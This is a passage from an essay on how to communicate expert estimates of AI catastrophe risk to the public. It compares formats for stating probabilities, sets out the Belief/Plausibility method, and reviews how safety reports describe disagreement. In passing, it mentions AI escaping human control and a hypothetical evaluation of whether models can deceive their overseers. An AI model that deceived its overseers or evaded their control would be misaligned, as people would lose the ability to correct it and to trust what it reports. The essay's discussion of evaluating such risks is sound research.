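The comparison could also be made with the roles reversed. In 2020, people who said that scientists might be doing dangerous work they could not contain were accused of spreading a conspiracy theory. In 2026, people who fear a catastrophe say the same about AI companies, and Trump calls their warnings a conspiracy. If the virologists' mistake has a lesson for AI, it is that both the worried and the sceptical deserve a fair hearing, because both groups include people with reasonable suspicions that their opponents would find it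 convenient to dismiss.

This reply answers a careful version of the objection, but many readers will be less careful and may remember only that someone mentioned AI sceptics and conspiracy theories together. The best protection is to use the term "conspiracy theory" for particular claims, such as Trump's alleged plot against AI and data centres, and never for a person or a whole side.

It also helps to answer sceptics' arguments in detail. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues against six specific claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that humans could limit the risk through control even without alignment (training AI to share human values). Readers can judge that argument without guessing at anyone's motives.

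### Climate change and nuclear weapons

Climate change is in some ways a better match for AI than the virus is. Like AI, it involves forecasts that depend on what people do, and powerful industries that might lose money if governments act. It is also the better guide to how someone might use doubt to delay a law. But AI researchers have no consensus about extinction comparable to the one among climate scientists about warming. Field, who likens scepticism about AI risk to scepticism about climate change, also warns that undue alarm about AI could do harm. Anyone who makes the comparison without such a warning risks repeating the virologists' mistake of treating an open question as settled.

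People who study AI governance often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and military uses and could cause harm on a global scale. But the differences are large. Governments saw at Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, while they still disagree about the risks of AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread easily once released.

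The part of Hatz's review on the years before the atomic bomb is more relevant here than most of its lessons, which concern treaties, inspections and safety rules and have little bearing on how the public responds to uncertain experts. The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw the danger, warned policymakers and urged his colleagues to keep their research on fission secret. Hatz cites one study that found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success, and another that describes how Soviet spies got around the far stricter secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Szilárd had a better reason for secrecy than the virologists, since he feared that someone would build a weapon, but his case suggests that experts should not count on keeping important knowledge to themselves.

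Hatz argues that an imperfect analogy can still be useful, for example by showing people what to avoid. The virus comparison is most useful as a warning of this kind. AI researchers, like virologists, can expect trouble if someone publishes private messages of theirs that don't match their public statements. The comparison is a poor guide to how likely an AI catastrophe is or who would be to blame for one.

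## Ways of stating AI risk estimates to non-experts

An AI researcher who publishes her odds must choose a format, and each one makes some kinds of misuse harder and others easier. The table shows the ten invented p(doom) estimates from earlier, which ranged from 0.1% to 90% with a median of 5%, in five formats.

| Format | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Single probability | The risk is 5%. |
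| Range | The risk is between 1% and 20%. |
| Full spread | Four of the ten experts put the risk at 2% or less, two at 5% and four at 10% or more. |
| Verbal scale | A catastrophe is very unlikely. |
| Separate likelihood and confidence | A catastrophe is very unlikely, but we have low confidence in this judgement. |

Each line is a defensible summary of the same ten answers. The range covers the middle six answers, and the verbal scale uses the IPCC's terms.

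### Numbers and words

A single probability is short, easy to compare with other estimates, and hard to reinterpret later. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI policy, Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%, which explained much of their disagreement.

Readers can't tell from a bare number what event it covers, by what date, or how the speaker arrived at it. One writer on an online forum gives two figures, 42.22% for an "inside view" and 17.42% "all things considered", and anyone quoting the writer can pick whichever suits them. Both figures have two decimal places, which suggests more precision than anyone has about AI risk.

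A range avoids that false precision and, in the experiments described earlier, barely reduced trust in its source. Those experiments used statistics such as unemployment, so applying the result to p(doom) takes some judgement. Readers also can't tell whether "1% to 20%" reflects one person's uncertainty or disagreement among several people unless the writer adds a label such as "the middle six of ten experts". Anyone who wants a bigger number can quote the top end, as Fox News did when it reported that virologists had given a laboratory leak a probability of "up to 30%".

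Reporting the full spread of estimates stops anyone from presenting a divided panel as united. It is the most useful format for a government choosing between cheap and expensive precautions, because it shows how many experts put the risk above or below the level at which the expensive ones become worthwhile. The experiments suggest that visible disagreement makes a message somewhat less persuasive, and a partisan can still quote only one group. Readers can also easily confuse the two percentages in a sentence like "40% of experts put the risk at 10% or more", where the first is a share of experts and the second is a level of risk. Writing "four in ten experts" probably helps, though that is a judgement.

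Verbal scales are easy to read but work badly for small risks. The IPCC calls anything up to 1% "exceptionally unlikely" and anything up to 10% "very unlikely". A 0.12% risk and a 1% risk therefore get the same label, although only the 1% risk would justify the $5 million dam repairs, which are worth making above 0.5%. Institutions also define the words differently. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55% to 80%, while the IPCC uses it only from 66%, so a 60% chance is "likely" to the analysts and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. Someone arguing against action can also quote "very unlikely" and let readers assume it means "negligible".

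Separate ratings of likelihood and confidence prevent people from mistaking a guess for a measurement, but the IPCC took time to settle on them. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares its fourth and fifth assessments, each of the three working groups used its own system in the fourth. One mostly used likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and the third rated only the amount of evidence and how far the literature agreed. For the fifth assessment, the IPCC gave all three groups common guidance, which allows summaries such as "limited evidence, medium agreement".

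An IPCC-style rating for human extinction from AI would probably be "limited evidence, low agreement". Authors who followed the rule of giving a probability only when they have high confidence would then publish no p(doom). This would prevent misquotation but leave governments without a number to work with. The intelligence agencies do give a likelihood with low confidence, which is more informative but easier to misread. Under their analytic standards, writers should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. The last line of the table breaks that rule, and a hasty reader could take it to mean that a catastrophe is fairly likely.

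### Belief and Plausibility

A low confidence rating means that the evidence is poor, but it doesn't show which side has more of it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

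An expert's answers divide a total weight of 1 into three parts: the weight of evidence for a catastrophe (C), the weight against it (N) and the undecided remainder (I), which represents ignorance. Belief is the weight in favour, and Plausibility is everything that the evidence against has not removed:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Suppose an expert assigns 0.2 to the evidence for a catastrophe and 0.3 to the evidence against it, leaving 0.5 undecided. Belief in a catastrophe is then 0.2, and its Plausibility is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The difference of 0.5 is the expert's ignorance.

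Lohn explains the idea with a die that someone has only partly examined. A ten-sided die matches the numbers here if two sides are known to have stars, three are known to be blank, and five have not been seen. The chance of rolling a star is 0.2 (the Belief) if all the unseen sides are blank, and 0.7 (the Plausibility) if they all have stars. Lohn calculates a single probability as C/(C + N), which gives 0.2/0.5, or 40%. This assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones.

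The method can show that two people disagree about something other than what a reader would infer from their probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussions, the sceptics began with a median estimate of 0.1% and the worried participants with 25%, but Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Undecided | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
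|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Worried participants | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 25% |

In this version, both groups think there is almost no positive evidence for a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much evidence there is against one. The numbers are only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn infers from the arguments each group made that their Beliefs did differ. But nobody asked the groups the extra questions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

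The probabilities in the table are also very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the worried participants moved just 0.001 of the weight from "against" to "for", their probability would rise from 25% to 75%, but no one can weigh the evidence about human extinction that precisely.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. The 32% is higher than either expert's own figure because both rules treat the experts' evidence as independent, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a different technique that works more like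 averaging.

Dempster's rule, one of the two, can also produce absurd results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule discards every combination of conflicting diagnoses, which leaves only the tumour, with a combined Belief of 100%.

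Lohn acknowledges the rival rules and the paradoxes, and concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice at calibrating them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes p(doom) as "pseudo-quantification", a term that could apply just as well to three invented numbers as to one.

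The vocabulary is the biggest problem for the general public. "Experts rate AI catastrophe 99.85% plausible" would quote the table correctly but terrify people for no good reason. An opponent of regulation could quote the same experts as having "0.05% belief" in a catastrophe. The method therefore gives each side a more extreme number than the original 25%. Lohn himself expects that some Plausibility figures will be alarmingly large and may encourage more aggressive policy.

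The two questions are still worth asking, but experts should answer them in words. An expert who says "I put it at 25%, but there is little direct evidence either way" gives a minister most of the information that Belief and Plausibility figures would. This recommendation is based on judgement, because Lohn had not seen anyone use Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, let alone test them on lay readers.

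### How the International AI Safety Report describes disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international review of AI risks. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers for it. The senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of that risk are too unreliable to use. The report describes the disagreement mostly in words.

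Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on AI escaping human control "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios "implausible", while others think they are "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because the results could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Explaining these differences is more useful than giving only a probability of catastrophe, because readers can then see what evidence might bring the experts closer together.

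The word "some" is the weakness, because it could mean 5% of experts or 60%. A reader can't tell whether the two camps are equal in size, and either one can claim to be the mainstream. The paper does better when it gives figures. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, and the paper reports both instead of blending them. But it then adds that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, without making clear which forecasters.

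They present four scenarios for the period to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and say there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. Each comes with a historical parallel, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960, or DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster. Scenarios stop readers from fixing on one date, as many did with *AI 2027*. However, without odds, readers may assume that each scenario has a 25% chance, and a lobbyist can quote whichever is most convenient.

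Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, and they included a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Daily AI Bites' *THE ALARM BELLS ARE DEAFENING* still announced that more than 100 AI experts "Confirm We Are Already Past The Point of No Return". Careful wording did not prevent this distortion, but anyone can cite it to refute the headline.

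### Estimates that change

"Current systems" in that passage means the systems of late 2025, because the passage draws on evidence published before December of that year. AI is advancing so quickly that an undated claim soon becomes misleading. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, put the doubling time at four to seven months.

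The panel describes its report as a snapshot that "requires a commitment to revision" and lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI helps terrorists make biological weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a panel member said at the launch that the figures ran through May, which already felt like a while ago. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates between editions of their annual report for the same reason.

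Organisations should also keep their old forecasts visible, with the results beside them. The February report includes a forecast that AI had a 50% chance of scoring 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. The next edition could set that forecast beside the 94% that Benjamin Todd reports for September 2026, after checking that both figures cover the same problems. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) says he makes predictions every year and later grades them. However, the three he mentions in his introduction all came true, and a fair record has to display failures just as prominently.

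Forecasters can prepare people for a revision by saying in advance what would cause one. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She expects outside evaluators to establish within two years whether leading models can reliably deceive their overseers, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that they can. If so, she will raise her estimate to 25%. If not, she will lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent, because the average of her possible future estimates equals her present one:

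0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%

If a forecaster saw a 25% chance of bad news and planned to raise her estimate to 25% on bad news but stay at 10% on good news, the average of her planned estimates would be 13.75%, so she should already have given a higher estimate than 10%. Critics can use this test to check a forecaster they suspect of bias. It also protects an honest forecaster, who can show that she announced what would change her estimate before she knew which way it would move.

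An expert who revises her estimate should say whether she has new evidence, has changed her reasoning, or is answering a different question. One forum writer who gave two p(doom) figures did this well, explaining that new evidence had raised the estimate modestly and that most of the increase came from a change to the model. Without this explanation, readers would have thought the world had become much more dangerous.

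The vaccine experiments described earlier support admitting from the start that an estimate may change. They did not test keeping a public record of old estimates or listing what would change an estimate, so those recommendations rest on judgement.

### Rewriting a headline

An accurate replacement for the January 2024 headline that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be:

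> In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave very different odds that AI would eventually cause human extinction or leave people permanently powerless. Half put the chance at 5% or less, while more than a third put it at 10% or more. These are personal judgements, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk.

| Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open with the year | Makes it harder to pass off an old survey as new | Judgement |
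| Name both outcomes | The 5% was never for extinction alone | Accuracy |
| Give numbers instead of "the risk is uncertain" | Vague hedges cost more trust than numerical ranges | Experiments, though not on p(doom) |
| Show the disagreement | A median alone would hide it, even if it is more persuasive | Judgement; experiments suggest a small cost |
| Count people in words and risk in percentages | Keeps the two kinds of number apart | Judgement |
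| Put both groups in one sentence | A partisan has to cut the sentence to hide one of them | Judgement |
| Explain why these are only judgements | In a vaccine experiment, giving a reason for uncertainty did no apparent harm | One experiment |
| Avoid the term "low confidence" | Readers may take it to mean "unlikely" | Judgement, from the CIA's finding on COVID-19 |

A writer can test the statement by trying to misuse it. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger could quote only "Half put the chance at 5% or less". That would be true, but anyone who checks the full sentence will find the group it leaves out.

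An alarmist could distort the statement more easily. "More than a third of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction" sounds like a fair paraphrase, but it leaves out the possibility that people survive but are disempowered. This omission is easy to make because the statement names the outcomes in one sentence and gives the odds in the next. Changing "the chance" to "the chance of one or the other" would remind people who quote the odds that they cover both outcomes.

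The last sentence is the easiest to exploit. A politician could announce that scientists admit they have "no reliable way to calculate the risk" and conclude that regulation can wait. Adding a few words makes the same sentence inconvenient for him:

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave very different odds that AI would eventually cause human extinction or leave people permanently powerless. Half put the chance of one or the other at 5% or less, while more than a third put it at 10% or more. These are personal judgements, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk or to rule it out.

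Joining a claim to its qualification makes a selective quotation easier to spot, but doesn't prevent it. Someone can still end the quotation at "calculate the risk", much as Senator Rand Paul cut short a quotation from Anthony Fauci's diary.

An editor with room for ten words could write the headline "AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophe risk, 2023 survey finds". It contains no estimate that could be quoted out of context, but readers would have to open the article to learn how large the risk might be.
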